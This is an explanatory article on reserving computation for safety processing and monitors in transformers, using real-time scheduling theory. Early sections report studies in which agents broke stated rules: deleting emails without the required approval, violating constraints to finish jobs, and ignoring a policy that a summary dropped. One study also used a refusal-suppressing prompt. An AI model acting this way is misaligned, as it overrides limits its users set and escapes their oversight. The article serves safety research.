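# Guaranteeing computation for safety in transformers: lessons from real-time scheduling

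## What it means to reserve computation for safety

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer can process only so much text at once, store only so many intermediate results and run on only so much hardware. Its safety processing, the computation by which it detects harm, follows a prohibition or decides to refuse or stop, shares these limits with everything else it does. Reserving computation for safety means setting aside part of a limited resource for that processing, so that nothing else can use it up. Engineers have long reserved processor time in this way for the control systems of aircraft and cars. Whether transformers need something similar is a newer question, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

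For example, a user asks an agent, a language model that uses software tools in a loop, to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. At first the agent does so. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user tells it to continue cleaning but doesn't mention approval again, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed.

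Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* to introduce a controlled test. An agent did something similar to a real inbox in February 2026. They wrote 103 tasks, each with its own safety rule stated early in the conversation, and ran every task in four versions. The history before the final request was either short or long, and the final request either restated the rule or did not. With a short history, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs, whether or not the request restated the rule. With a long history, it did so in 1.0% of runs when the request restated the rule and 12.4% when it did not. The long histories held only about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rule was still in the text the model received.

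So the intervening text made the agent less likely to follow the rule. Perhaps the text took up a limited resource that the model needed to apply the rule. To judge that explanation, we need to know which of the model's resources are limited.

### How a transformer produces an answer

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

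Attention is where tokens compete. A layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. For the current token a head computes a query, and for every token so far it has a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The head scores each key against the query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

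Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The attention share of a rule is the total weight on its tokens. Since the weights sum to one, a passage can gain share only if other passages lose it. If a head spread its weight evenly, a rule of 50 tokens would have a share of 5% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.5% in a context of 10,000. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gives the general form, in which the share of a fixed prompt under even attention shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of tokens generated after it. Trained heads spread their weight far from evenly, so a rule's real share can be well above or below this baseline.

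The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so a server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This cache can get large. In an example from *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook How To Scale Your Model by researchers then at Google DeepMind, a model with 64 layers needs 8 GiB to cache 8,000 tokens, or about a megabyte per token. Some servers save space by deleting entries, which is called eviction. The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, sets another limit. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software around the model often replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Safety rules are often in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation, and they take up space in the cache and the context window like any other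 text.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the router picks four of 60.

Many models also write reasoning tokens, working text that comes before the answer, and each token requires another pass through the layers. A monitor is a separate classifier or model that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions, and it needs its own computation. Shen and colleagues add a simple rule-based check of this kind to their agent. It compares each proposed action with the stored rules and can block the action before it takes effect.

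### Why arithmetic is not the scarce resource

A dense model performs the same number of operations for a token at a given position whatever the text means, so safety processing does not wait for its turn as a program on a busy computer does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* counts one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token, whether the token belongs to a recipe or to a threat. Attention adds operations that grow with the number of preceding tokens, regardless of what those tokens mean. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that these operations outnumber the rest only beyond about 64,000 tokens in a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide.

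If some components of a dense model detect harm, they run in full on every token, and no other component can run in their place. However, the quality of their inputs can vary. When attention brings in little information about a rule, the later layers still perform every multiplication, but on inputs that barely represent the rule.

Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* that most large language models spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, but they list designs that stop early on easy tokens, skip layers, or repeat a block of layers a variable number of times. Mixture-of-experts models can also vary the amount. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) compares two routing methods that give some tokens more experts than others, and under one of them the first token of a sequence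 gets about ten on average. In models like these, a token can receive too little computation, but more might not help. Moosa and colleagues trained models that learned to spend extra steps on harder problems, and the extra steps did not let them solve problems larger than those in their training.

### Five things that do run short

In an ordinary dense or mixture-of-experts model, competition arises over five other things. In computing, a task starves when it cannot get a resource it needs because other tasks keep taking it. Starvation therefore requires competition as well as a shortage. If an operator halves a resource and every task loses half, the resource is scarce, but a task starves only if other tasks keep taking what it needs.

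| Resource | Who competes | What starvation would look like | What a reserve would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | The tokens of a rule and all other tokens in the context | The rule is still in the context but carries almost no weight when the model chooses an action | A minimum weight on the rule's tokens |
| Expert slots | Experts that contribute to refusal and all other experts | The few slots for a token go to other experts, and refusal weakens | Experts that run for every token, or a full set of experts at the moments that matter for refusal |
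| Memory (cache and context window) | Rules, task history, documents and tool outputs | Eviction deletes the rule's cache entries, or a summary leaves the rule out | Pinning: a mark that protects the rule from eviction and compaction |
| Generated tokens | Reasoning about whether to act, reasoning about how to act, and the answer itself | The model reaches its token limit, or commits to an answer, before it has considered the rule | A number of tokens that only the safety check may use |
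| Server time | A monitor and every other job on the same hardware | The monitor's verdict arrives after the action | A guaranteed portion of processor time, or separate hardware |

Reserving one resource does not protect another. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, points out that pinning a system prompt in the cache makes the model faster but does not affect the prompt's share of attention. The model can still read the prompt's rules, but later text can outweigh them.

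The word "budget" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either a limit on computation or a guarantee of it. *It's Time* (2016) describes a scheduling design for the operating-system kernel seL4 in which each thread of a program has a budget. This budget is a hard limit on the time the thread may use in a given period, but does not guarantee it any. In *An Analytical Solution for Probabilistic Guarantees of Reservation Based Soft Real-Time Systems* (2016), a task gets a set amount of processor time in every period regardless of what the other tasks do. Only this second kind of budget is a reserve. A maximum number of reasoning tokens stops a model from reasoning for too long, but it does not ensure that any of the reasoning concerns the rule. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a fixed allowance of reasoning tokens that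 a system divides among many queries. This allowance is not a reserve for safety either, because a query's portion can go entirely to the task.

### Reduction, starvation and cause

An argument for reserving computation rests on three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Reduction:** the amount of some resource fell, or the demand for it grew.
- **Starvation:** safety processing received less of the resource.
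- **Cause:** behaviour became less safe for that reason.

Reducing context or computation does not always starve safety processing. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) concludes from experiments with agents that a shorter context "is not inherently unsafe"; it becomes dangerous when it leaves out the rules that limit what the agent may do. A summary that drops old tool outputs but keeps the rules takes nothing from safety processing. Running fewer experts does not always make a model less safe either. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with about two thirds of their usual experts and a prompt designed to suppress refusals. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose significantly in three models and fell in two others.

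Showing that starvation causes a failure is harder than showing that it occurs, and for attention share the evidence is mixed. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% in small models, on the theory that these words relay information through a sentence. The change did not improve the models' use of earlier text, and it may have harmed one model. Xiang added a bias that offset the dilution of an instruction, and the model followed the instruction more often, but it predicted text slightly less well and tended to echo the instruction. The two results are compatible, since one intervention raised attention on function words and the other on an instruction. But they show that text which received less attention did not necessarily have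 less effect, so behaviour has to be measured alongside attention share.

Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to what happened inside the model. Gamage placed formatting rules in a file that the model read at the start of a long debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention. That may be right, but the experiment measured responses, not attention weights, so starvation remains a hypothesis. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, offer a rival explanation for rule-breaking in long tasks. They gave agents jobs that could be finished only by breaking a documented constraint, and found that persistence, the tendency to keep working until the job is done, raised violations from 29.2% to 58.3%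 across four models. An agent can take full account of a rule and still break it to finish the job, even when no resource runs short.

The clearest example of all three claims so far concerns memory. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave one model, GLM-5.1, a request that a standing policy prohibited. The model never violated the policy when it was visible in a long, uncompressed history. When a shorter summary that omitted the policy replaced the history, the model violated it in 60% of runs. Adding the policy back to the same summary returned the rate to zero.

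The inbox experiment falls somewhat short of this. Shen and colleagues show that longer histories made agents less safe and that restating a rule restored most of the lost safety, but they assume diluted attention in their mathematics. Restating a rule gives it more tokens in the context, puts it closer to the decision, and tells the agent that it applies to the new request. The experiment does not separate these effects.

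### Where there is a scheduler and where there is none

"Starvation", "priority" and "reserve" are terms from scheduling, the part of computer science that deals with which task runs when. They are analogies when applied to the inside of a neural network, which has no scheduler, queue or deadlines. Each attention head computes all its weights at once from a formula. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 engineering article from Anthropic, describes models as having an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. This is a fair description of weights that sum to one, but nobody allocates the budget, and the head has a full unit of weight to distribute again at the next token. The router in a mixture-of-experts model is closer to a scheduler because it selects which experts run, but it selects them by score and has no separate measure of how serious it would be to leave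 one out.

The analogy has another weakness. Reserving processor time is useful because a program that gets enough time will finish its work. Nobody has established anything comparable for attention, and Dangal and Shakya's null result is a reason not to assume it.

Memory is an intermediate case because a reserve can be a real mechanism there, although it protects storage rather than time. Ordinary software decides which cache entries to evict and what goes into a summary, so a programmer can program it never to remove a given passage. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) found that common eviction policies delete far more of some instructions than of others, and they changed the policies to treat instructions more evenly.

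Scheduling terms apply literally to the servers that run language models. The scheduler in vLLM, a widely used program for running these models, serves requests that are already producing tokens before it admits new prompts, and it fills each batch up to a set number of tokens. When cache space runs out, according to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, it interrupts some requests and recomputes them later. Requests can also starve, meaning that they wait indefinitely while others are served. *ProServe* (2025) notes that a scheduler which always serves high-priority requests first starves the low-priority ones, and its own design sets capacity aside for important requests that have yet to arrive. *Chimera* (2026) uses aging, an old remedy for starvation. Its scheduler counts how often it has passed over a request and moves the request to the front once the count passes a threshold. Fair treatment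 over the long run does not guarantee a prompt response. In the measurements of *Token Latency Fairness* (2026), one heavy client could delay the first token of another client's response by up to a factor of ten, even on servers with schedulers designed for fairness. A monitor that shares a server with the model it watches can face the same delays.

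## How real-time systems guarantee processor time

A monitor has to produce its result before the action it concerns. Engineers met the same kind of deadline when computers began to control machinery. Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, gave the example of a computer that points an antenna at a spacecraft. Each calculation has to finish within a fixed time, and a single late result is a failure, however fast the others were. They called such systems hard real-time, in contrast to soft real-time systems, where it is enough for most responses to arrive soon. The resulting theory concerns separate programs that share a processor.

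### Three tasks on one processor

Real-time scheduling theory describes a recurring task by three numbers. The execution time C is the longest that one uninterrupted run of the task can take. The period T is the time between consecutive requests for the task. The deadline D is the time allowed from a request to the end of its run. In the simplest case D equals T, so each run must finish before the next request arrives. The task's utilisation, C/T, is the fraction of processor time it needs.

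Suppose one processor runs three tasks for a language model service: a safety check, a text generator, and logging. The figures are invented.

| Task | C | T and D | C/T | Worst response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | 20 ms | 100 ms | 0.20 | 20 ms |
| Generator | 60 ms | 150 ms | 0.40 | 80 ms |
| Logging | 30 ms | 200 ms | 0.15 | 130 ms |

Total utilisation is 0.75, so the processor is idle a quarter of the time. A run could still miss its deadline if the idle time comes too late. Whether any run does depends on how the scheduler chooses which task to run.

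Under rate-monotonic scheduling, each task has a fixed priority, and tasks with shorter periods rank higher. The safety check interrupts the generator whenever it has work to do, and both interrupt logging. Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed ranking meets all the deadlines, this one does too. They also proved that n tasks will always meet their deadlines under it if

total C/T ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

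The bound is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. The example passes with a value of 0.75.

The bound is below 1 because, with some combinations of periods, a task can miss its deadline even when total utilisation is below 1. Suppose two tasks have periods of 100 and 141 ms and need 41 and 59 ms of processor time in each period. If both start at once, the faster task runs until 41 ms and the slower one until 100 ms. The faster task then runs again until 141 ms, which is the slower task's deadline. If either task needed one more millisecond, the slower task would miss that deadline, although total utilisation is only 0.83.

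This test is quick but cautious, since many sets of tasks that fail it would still meet their deadlines. An exact test computes the worst response time R of each task, the longest possible wait from request to finish:

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tj⌉ Cj

The sum runs over all tasks j of higher priority, and ⌈R/Tj⌉, which is R/Tj rounded up, is the number of times task j can make a request during the wait. The equation assumes that all tasks make a request at the same moment, which Liu and Layland proved to be the worst case. R is on both sides, so one starts with R = C and recalculates until R stops changing. For logging, R starts at 30 ms. Adding one run of each other task brings it to 110 ms. By then the safety check has made a second request, which brings R to 130 ms, and no other request arrives before then. So logging always finishes within 130 ms, before its deadline of 200 ms.

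The exact test also shows how much longer the generator could run. If it needed 80 ms instead of 60, total utilisation would be 0.88, far above the quick bound, but logging would still finish within 150 ms. At 81 ms, logging would have to wait for a second run of the generator and miss its deadline.

Earliest-deadline-first scheduling always runs the task with the nearest deadline, so the tasks have no fixed ranking. Liu and Layland proved that this method meets all deadlines if and only if total C/T is at most 1. Suppose a task misses a deadline at time t, and the processor has been busy since the start with work due by t. Then that work must add up to more than t. But task i can have at most t/Ti runs due by then, each of length Ci, so the sum of Ci/Ti must exceed 1. (The full proof also covers idle periods and work that is due later.) In the example, the generator could take up to 97.5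 ms per run without any task missing its deadline.

### When one task overruns

Both tests rely on the stated execution times. If the generator begins to need 150 ms per run instead of 60, demand rises to 0.20 + 1.00 + 0.15 = 1.35, and no scheduler can meet every deadline.

Earliest-deadline-first now protects none of the tasks. If all three start together and late runs continue until they finish, the generator is late on its first run, and the scheduler keeps choosing its overdue work because that work has the earliest deadline. The fourth safety check, due at 400 ms, finishes at 410 ms, and the fifth, due at 500 ms, finishes at 610 ms. *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions* calls this a domino effect, in which the first missed deadline can cause all the later ones. Buttazzo (2005), in *Rate Monotonic vs. EDF*, cites a theorem that, over a long overload, every task's average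 period is multiplied by the total demand. The safety check would run every 135 ms on average instead of every 100 ms.

Rate-monotonic scheduling protects the safety check in this case, but only because the check has the shortest period. The generator takes all the remaining time and logging never runs, which is starvation in the strict sense. If the check needed 40 ms every 200 ms, which is still a fifth of the processor, the generator would have higher priority and the check would never run. Periods and deadlines express how soon a task is due but not its criticality, which is how serious it is if the task fails or finishes late.

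An overrun in one task can make any other task miss its deadline, except the one with the highest priority. Buttazzo describes the idea that the slowest tasks always fail first as a common misconception and gives a counterexample with four tasks. When the fastest task overruns briefly, the second-fastest misses its deadline and the slowest does not.

### Capping the generator

The remedy is to hold the generator to the time it asked for. Luca Abeni and Giorgio Buttazzo proposed a widely used way to do this in 1998, the constant bandwidth server. "Server" here means a set of accounts that the scheduler keeps for a task, not a machine. Linux includes a version of it, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* sets out the rules. For a generator with a budget of 60 ms and a period of 150 ms, they work as follows:

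1. When the generator first has work, it receives 60 ms of budget and a deadline 150 ms away. The scheduler always runs the task with the earliest deadline.
2. While the generator runs, the scheduler subtracts the time from its budget.
3. If the budget reaches zero, the scheduler stops the generator until its current deadline, even if its work is unfinished.
4. At that deadline, the generator receives another 60 ms, and its deadline moves 150 ms later.
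5. If the generator pauses and later has work again, the scheduler compares its remaining budget with the time left before its deadline. With 40 ms of budget and 50 ms to go, it could claim 80% of the processor for a while, though it reserved only 40%. In that case, it starts afresh with a full budget and a new deadline 150 ms away.

If one run of the generator again needs 150 ms, it runs from 20 to 80 ms and stops. It receives another 60 ms of processor time after the 150 ms mark and the last 30 ms after the 300 ms mark, and it finishes at 350 ms, far too late. The safety check and logging meet every deadline. If the generator keeps needing 150 ms in every period, its backlog grows, but the other tasks are unaffected. Baruah, Goossens and Lipari, in *Implementing constant-bandwidth servers upon multiprocessor platforms*, describe the effect as each application seeming to run on a slower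 processor of its own. The generator's processor would run at 40% of the real one's speed.

In the 1998 design, Buttazzo explains, the scheduler postpones a task's deadline when its budget runs out, instead of stopping the task. The generator gets its next 60 ms at once, but its deadline moves from 150 ms to 300 ms. The safety check and logging therefore take priority, and the generator can use any time they leave idle. In the example, it finishes at 270 ms instead of 350 ms, and the other tasks still meet their deadlines.

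Capping the generator's processor time does not by itself guarantee time for the safety check. The guarantee depends on the sum of all the caps. Here they add up to 0.75 of the processor, and earliest-deadline-first scheduling can deliver any total up to 1, so each task will receive its full budget in every period. The sum therefore has to be checked before a new task is accepted, which is called admission control. By default, Linux accepts reservations up to 95% of the processor and leaves the rest for ordinary programs. It would refuse a second monitor with a budget of 25 ms every 100 ms, because the total would reach 1.00.

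Linux can let a running task use time reserved for an idle one by making the running task's budget run down more slowly. In an example from the Linux documentation, two tasks each reserve half the processor. When one has been idle long enough, the other's budget runs down at half speed, so it can run for twice as long.

The safety check can also exhaust its budget. If one input takes 35 ms to check, the scheduler pauses the check after 20 ms, and the verdict arrives only in the next period. The guaranteed time is enough only if the budget covers the longest run, which the Linux documentation makes a condition for meeting hard deadlines.

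### How engineers find the longest run

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all permitted inputs and all starting states of the hardware. No method can find an upper bound on it for every program, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008, *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*). Real-time programmers avoid this problem by writing restricted programs, in which every loop has a maximum number of repetitions and recursion is absent or limited. A model that generates reasoning tokens until it produces a stop marker has no such maximum unless an operator sets one.

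Even for restricted programs, engineers usually don't know which input takes longest, so they can't just time the program on that input. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) describes several ways to analyze a program's timing without knowing that input.

Static analysis bounds a program's running time without running it. It works out which paths through the code are possible and how many times each loop can repeat, uses a model of the hardware to bound the time for each stretch of code, and then searches for the path with the largest total. Wherever the analysis cannot determine something, such as whether a piece of data will be in fast memory, it has to allow for every possibility. The result is a true upper bound if the hardware model is correct, but it may be far above any time that ever occurs.

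Measurement is simpler, and Wilhelm and colleagues called it the common method in most of industry. Engineers run the program on many inputs and record the longest time. This time can be lower than the true worst case but never higher, so they often add a margin, such as 20%. They choose the margin from experience, with no guarantee that it is large enough. Hybrid methods measure short stretches of code and use static analysis to combine the measurements. They don't need a hardware model, but they can't guarantee an upper bound either.

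Probabilistic analysis replaces the single bound with a distribution, so an engineer might state that a run exceeds 25 ms at most once in a billion runs. The most common approach uses extreme value theory to estimate the rare long times from a sample of measured ones. The estimate holds only if the sample resembles the conditions of later use, and Davis and Cucu-Grosjean warn that a single sample representing all of those conditions may not exist. This is a serious limit for a safety monitor, because the people it guards against can choose its inputs.

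Modern hardware makes all these methods harder to apply. Wilhelm and colleagues note that the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude with the state of the processor, including what is in its cache. This cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and instructions, and is different from a model's key-value cache. Assuming the slowest outcome at each step isn't safe either, because a faster step can sometimes make the whole program slower. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, this could happen when an instruction was found in the cache. The processor used the time saved to fetch instructions for a branch that the program then did not take. These displaced instructions that the program did need, and recovering from this took longer than a cache miss would have.

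When several processor cores share a cache, a program on one core can evict data used by a program on another. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) bounds the extra cache misses this can cause. A time bound for the safety check therefore depends on which programs run on the other cores, and an operator who adds a program may have to recalculate the bound.

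Execution times are harder to bound on graphics processing units (GPUs), which run most language models. *RTGPU* (2025) attributes much of the variation in these times to data transfers between the main processor and the GPU, which a scheduler cannot interrupt. Running several kernels (GPU programs) at once adds more variation. Bounds are still possible when the work has a known structure. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler for GPU tasks whose kernels depend on one another in a fixed order. The scheduler controls how many kernels run in parallel and adds dependencies between them, which makes the total time easier to predict. It lowered the worst-case completion time by up to 32.8% compared with earlier methods. This approach could apply to a monitor that performs the same sequence of operations on every input, but it would be harder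 to apply to one that writes an explanation of unpredictable length.

### Several estimates for one task

Cautious bounds make the scheduler reserve time that tasks seldom use. *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) compares reserved and measured times in three production avionics systems. The time reserved for a task was on average 21.4% above the longest time engineers had measured in the first system, 71.5% in the second and 33.9% in the third. In the third system, the reserved times added up to 93.1% of the processor's time, while the longest measured times added up to 58.9%.

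Vestal proposed that not every task needs the same caution. Aviation standards sort software into levels, from A, where an error might cause the loss of the aircraft, down to D, where it might cause inconvenience at worst. Vestal gave each task an execution-time estimate for each level, with the most cautious at level A. To check whether a task meets its deadline, the analysis uses the estimates for that task's level, both for the task and for all the tasks that can delay it.

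In the example, suppose ordinary tests put the generator at 60 ms and a cautious analysis puts it at 150 ms. Under a conventional analysis, which must use 150 ms throughout, demand is 1.35 and the system fails. Under Vestal's method, the safety check is at level A and the other two tasks are at level D. The safety check must meet its deadline even if the generator takes 150 ms, and it does because it has the highest priority. The generator and logging only need to meet their deadlines under the ordinary estimates, which give response times of 80 and 130 ms as before. The system passes because each task meets its deadline under the estimates required for its level.

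This approach also works for the slower safety check, which needs 40 ms every 200 ms and which the generator would otherwise starve. Vestal shows that ranking tasks by deadline is no longer the best choice once they differ in criticality. If the slower check ranks first, it finishes within 40 ms, the generator within 100 ms and logging within 130 ms. Alternatively, the check can be split into slices of 20 ms every 100 ms. Its period is then shorter than the generator's, so it ranks first under the usual rule.

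Vestal measured how much all execution times could be scaled up before a task missed a deadline. The best combination of methods raised this scaling factor by 11%, 42% and 59% in the three systems. Vestal called the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because the original data lacked separate estimates for each level and Vestal had to construct them.

Later researchers developed the idea into mixed-criticality scheduling, a rule for running systems as well as analysing them. By 2022, a survey of the field listed 660 related papers, according to a paper in the *WMC 2022 Proceedings*. In the standard version, a system starts in a normal mode, in which all tasks should meet their deadlines. If a critical task runs for longer than its ordinary estimate, the system changes to a critical mode, in which the scheduler may drop less critical tasks. For example, the safety check might normally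 take 20 ms but need up to 50 ms on a difficult input. If it needs 50 ms every time, total demand rises to 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 1.05, which exceeds the processor's capacity of 1. Dropping the generator and logging reduces demand to 0.50.

The main criticism is that the dropped work may matter too. A task at level B is less critical than one at level A, but losing it could still be dangerous. In the example, users would get no answers while the system was in its critical mode, and the log would be missing the entries for that period, which an investigator would want to read. An alternative is to give every task a value and have the scheduler complete as much value as possible. However, *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions* notes that no scheduler can do this optimally for every set of tasks without information about future requests.

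Many researchers have responded by reducing less critical work instead of dropping it. Guo and colleagues (2018), for example, propose such graceful degradation in *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling*, and other models require a minimum level of service for every task even in the critical mode. If the generator's budget fell from 60 to 30 ms, total demand would be 0.85, and logging could continue in full. A complete analysis would also have to cover the moment of the change, when unfinished work is already waiting. Other designs lengthen a task's period or let it skip an occasional run. All of these approaches require tasks that remain useful with less processor time. A generator is still useful if it produces text more slowly, but a safety check that stops halfway may give no verdict.

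### What the guarantees presuppose

All these methods need tasks that a scheduler can tell apart. The safety check in the example is a separate program, so the scheduler can track when it runs and measure how much time it has used. If the model itself recognised harm and refused while generating its answer, the scheduler would have only one task to manage, the generator. It could reserve 60 ms for the generator, but no part of that specifically for the refusal.

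The methods also need known bounds on how long tasks run and how often they make requests. Liu and Layland described regular requests and constant run times as perhaps the "most important and least defensible" of their assumptions. When requests are irregular or run times vary, an engineer has to plan for the longest run time and the shortest gap between requests, which may leave much of the processor idle. Rate-monotonic scheduling also assumes that only processor time matters and that memory and data transfers are negligible, according to TU Dresden's *Real-Time Scheduling* (2025). This assumption fits a language model server poorly, because the server may have to interrupt requests when its cache is full.

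Something outside the tasks must enforce the budgets. In Linux this is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can stop a program even if the program would otherwise keep running. An instruction to spend some reasoning on safety can't force a model to do so in the same way. Even with strict enforcement, a task can be delayed if it depends on another. If the safety check needs data that the logging task has locked, it must wait for logging to release the data, however large its own budget is. This problem is known as priority inversion.

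Finally, the system must reject any task whose needs it cannot guarantee. *Background on constant bandwidth resource allocation* describes this rule for systems in which tasks come and go, where each new task declares its needs in advance. Linux lets an administrator turn this check off. Tasks still have budgets, but these can add up to more time than the processor has, and according to the documentation, no guarantee then holds. Similarly, a company that accepts every request at busy times cannot guarantee computation for its monitor, even if it has set a budget for it.

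## How a minor task can delay a critical one

Priority inversion usually begins with shared data. Programs protect such data with a lock, which only one task can hold at a time. Otherwise the safety check might read a record while logging was halfway through changing it. The code that a task runs while it holds a lock is its locked section. (Programmers usually say "critical section", but the term has nothing to do with criticality.)

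Suppose the safety check has the highest priority, the generator the next highest and logging the lowest. Logging has locked the conversation record and needs to run for 10 more ms before it can release the lock. The safety check interrupts logging and tries to take the same lock, but has to wait for logging to release it. At that moment the generator receives 500 ms of work. The figures are again invented.

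| Time | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The check waits and the generator starts | The check waits and logging continues at the check's priority |
| 10 ms | The generator is still running | Logging releases the lock and the check starts |
| 30 ms | The generator is still running | The check finishes and the generator starts |
| 500 ms | The generator finishes and logging continues | The generator is still running |
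| 510 ms | Logging releases the lock and the check starts | The generator is still running |
| 530 ms | The check finishes | The generator finishes |

Without inheritance, the safety check waits 510 ms. Of that, 10 ms is unavoidable because logging has to leave the record in a consistent state. The other 500 ms go to the generator, which ranks below the check and never uses the record. This is priority inversion, and the wait has no upper limit because more medium-priority tasks could arrive while the generator runs. Capping the generator at 60 ms would reduce the wait to 70 ms, but every further medium-priority task could add its own budget.

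### Inheritance and ceilings

*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) analyses two remedies. Under basic priority inheritance, a task holding a lock that more important tasks are waiting for runs at the highest of their priorities until it releases the lock. In the example, logging runs at the safety check's priority for 10 ms, so the generator can't interrupt it. Priority also passes along a chain of waiting tasks, so if the check waits for logging and logging waits for a fourth task, the fourth task runs at the check's priority too.

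A simpler remedy would be to forbid interruptions during any locked section. Sha and colleagues consider this suitable only for very short sections, because an urgent task that doesn't use the shared data would also have to wait. Inheritance raises a task's priority only when a more important task is waiting for it, but it still delays tasks whose priority falls between the two. The generator starts 30 ms later than it otherwise would, and logging, which has lower priority, runs for 10 ms of that time.

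Inheritance also limits the wait. A less important task can block the check only if it is already in a locked section when the check arrives, since otherwise the check would interrupt it. Once the task leaves that section, the check runs first, so each such task can block the check at most once. Each lock can also block the check at most once, because only one task can hold it at a time. With n less important tasks and m locks, the check therefore waits for at most min(n, m) locked sections. For example, with three such tasks and four locks, it waits for at most three sections.

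These delays can still add up. Suppose the check needs both the conversation record and a list of rules. Logging has locked the record for another 10 ms, and the generator has interrupted logging and locked the rules for another 15 ms. The check has to wait 25 ms for both. The tasks can also deadlock. Suppose the generator has locked the rules and will next need the record. The check might interrupt it, lock the record and then need the rules. Each task would then wait for the other forever, and raising the generator's priority would not help.

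The priority ceiling protocol prevents both problems by sometimes refusing a task a lock that is free. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the priority of the most important task that may use it. A task can take a new lock only if its own priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. Otherwise it waits, and the task that blocks it inherits its priority. In the example, the check may use both locks, so both ceilings equal the check's priority. If the generator tries to lock the rules while logging holds the record, the system refuses. Logging continues, and a check that arrives now waits at most 10 ms, after which both locks are free.

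Under this protocol, a task waits for at most one locked section of a less important task. If two less important tasks could both block the check, both would have to be in locked sections when it arrived. To enter its section, the later task must have had a priority above the ceilings of all the locks the earlier one held. But the earlier task can block the check only if one of those ceilings is at least as high as the check's priority. The later task would then have a higher priority than the check, which contradicts the assumption that it is less important.

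The guarantee holds only if the designer knows in advance which tasks may use which locks, and if the check does not pause itself. Sha and colleagues show that a task that pauses itself n times can wait for up to n + 1 locked sections. A check that pauses twice for a reply from another computer could therefore wait for three locked sections.

Yodaiken (2002) criticises priority inheritance as inefficient and unreliable, and points out that the algorithm in the 1990 paper is wrong. Under one rule in that paper, a task that releases a lock returns to the priority it had when it took that lock. Suppose logging locks the record and then a second item. While logging holds both, the check begins to wait for the record, which raises logging to the check's priority. When logging releases the second item, the rule returns it to its original low priority, although the check is still waiting for the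 record. The generator can then interrupt logging, which causes the inversion again. A correct rule gives logging the highest priority among the tasks still waiting for it, and researchers have since used a computer proof checker to verify a corrected protocol. The correction does not answer Yodaiken's broader objection that it is better to reduce competition for shared resources than to manage its effects.

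### The resets on Mars

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its computer began resetting itself. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is a first-hand account by the leader of the flight software team.

One processor controlled the whole spacecraft. It exchanged data with the instruments over a shared connection in 125 ms cycles. The task that set up the exchanges for the next cycle had the highest priority among the spacecraft's own tasks, and the task that distributed the data that had arrived had the third-highest. In every cycle, each of these tasks checked that the other had finished, and the computer reset if the distribution task was late. The task for the weather instrument was among the least important.

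Most tasks read their instrument data from shared memory, but the weather task received its data as messages through a facility of the commercial operating system VxWorks. That facility used its own lock. The weather task took the lock, and several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it had finished releasing the lock. The distribution task then tried to send new weather data and had to wait for the lock. The medium-priority tasks kept running until the setup task started, found the distribution task unfinished and triggered a reset. The spacecraft kept all the data it had already collected, but it postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day.

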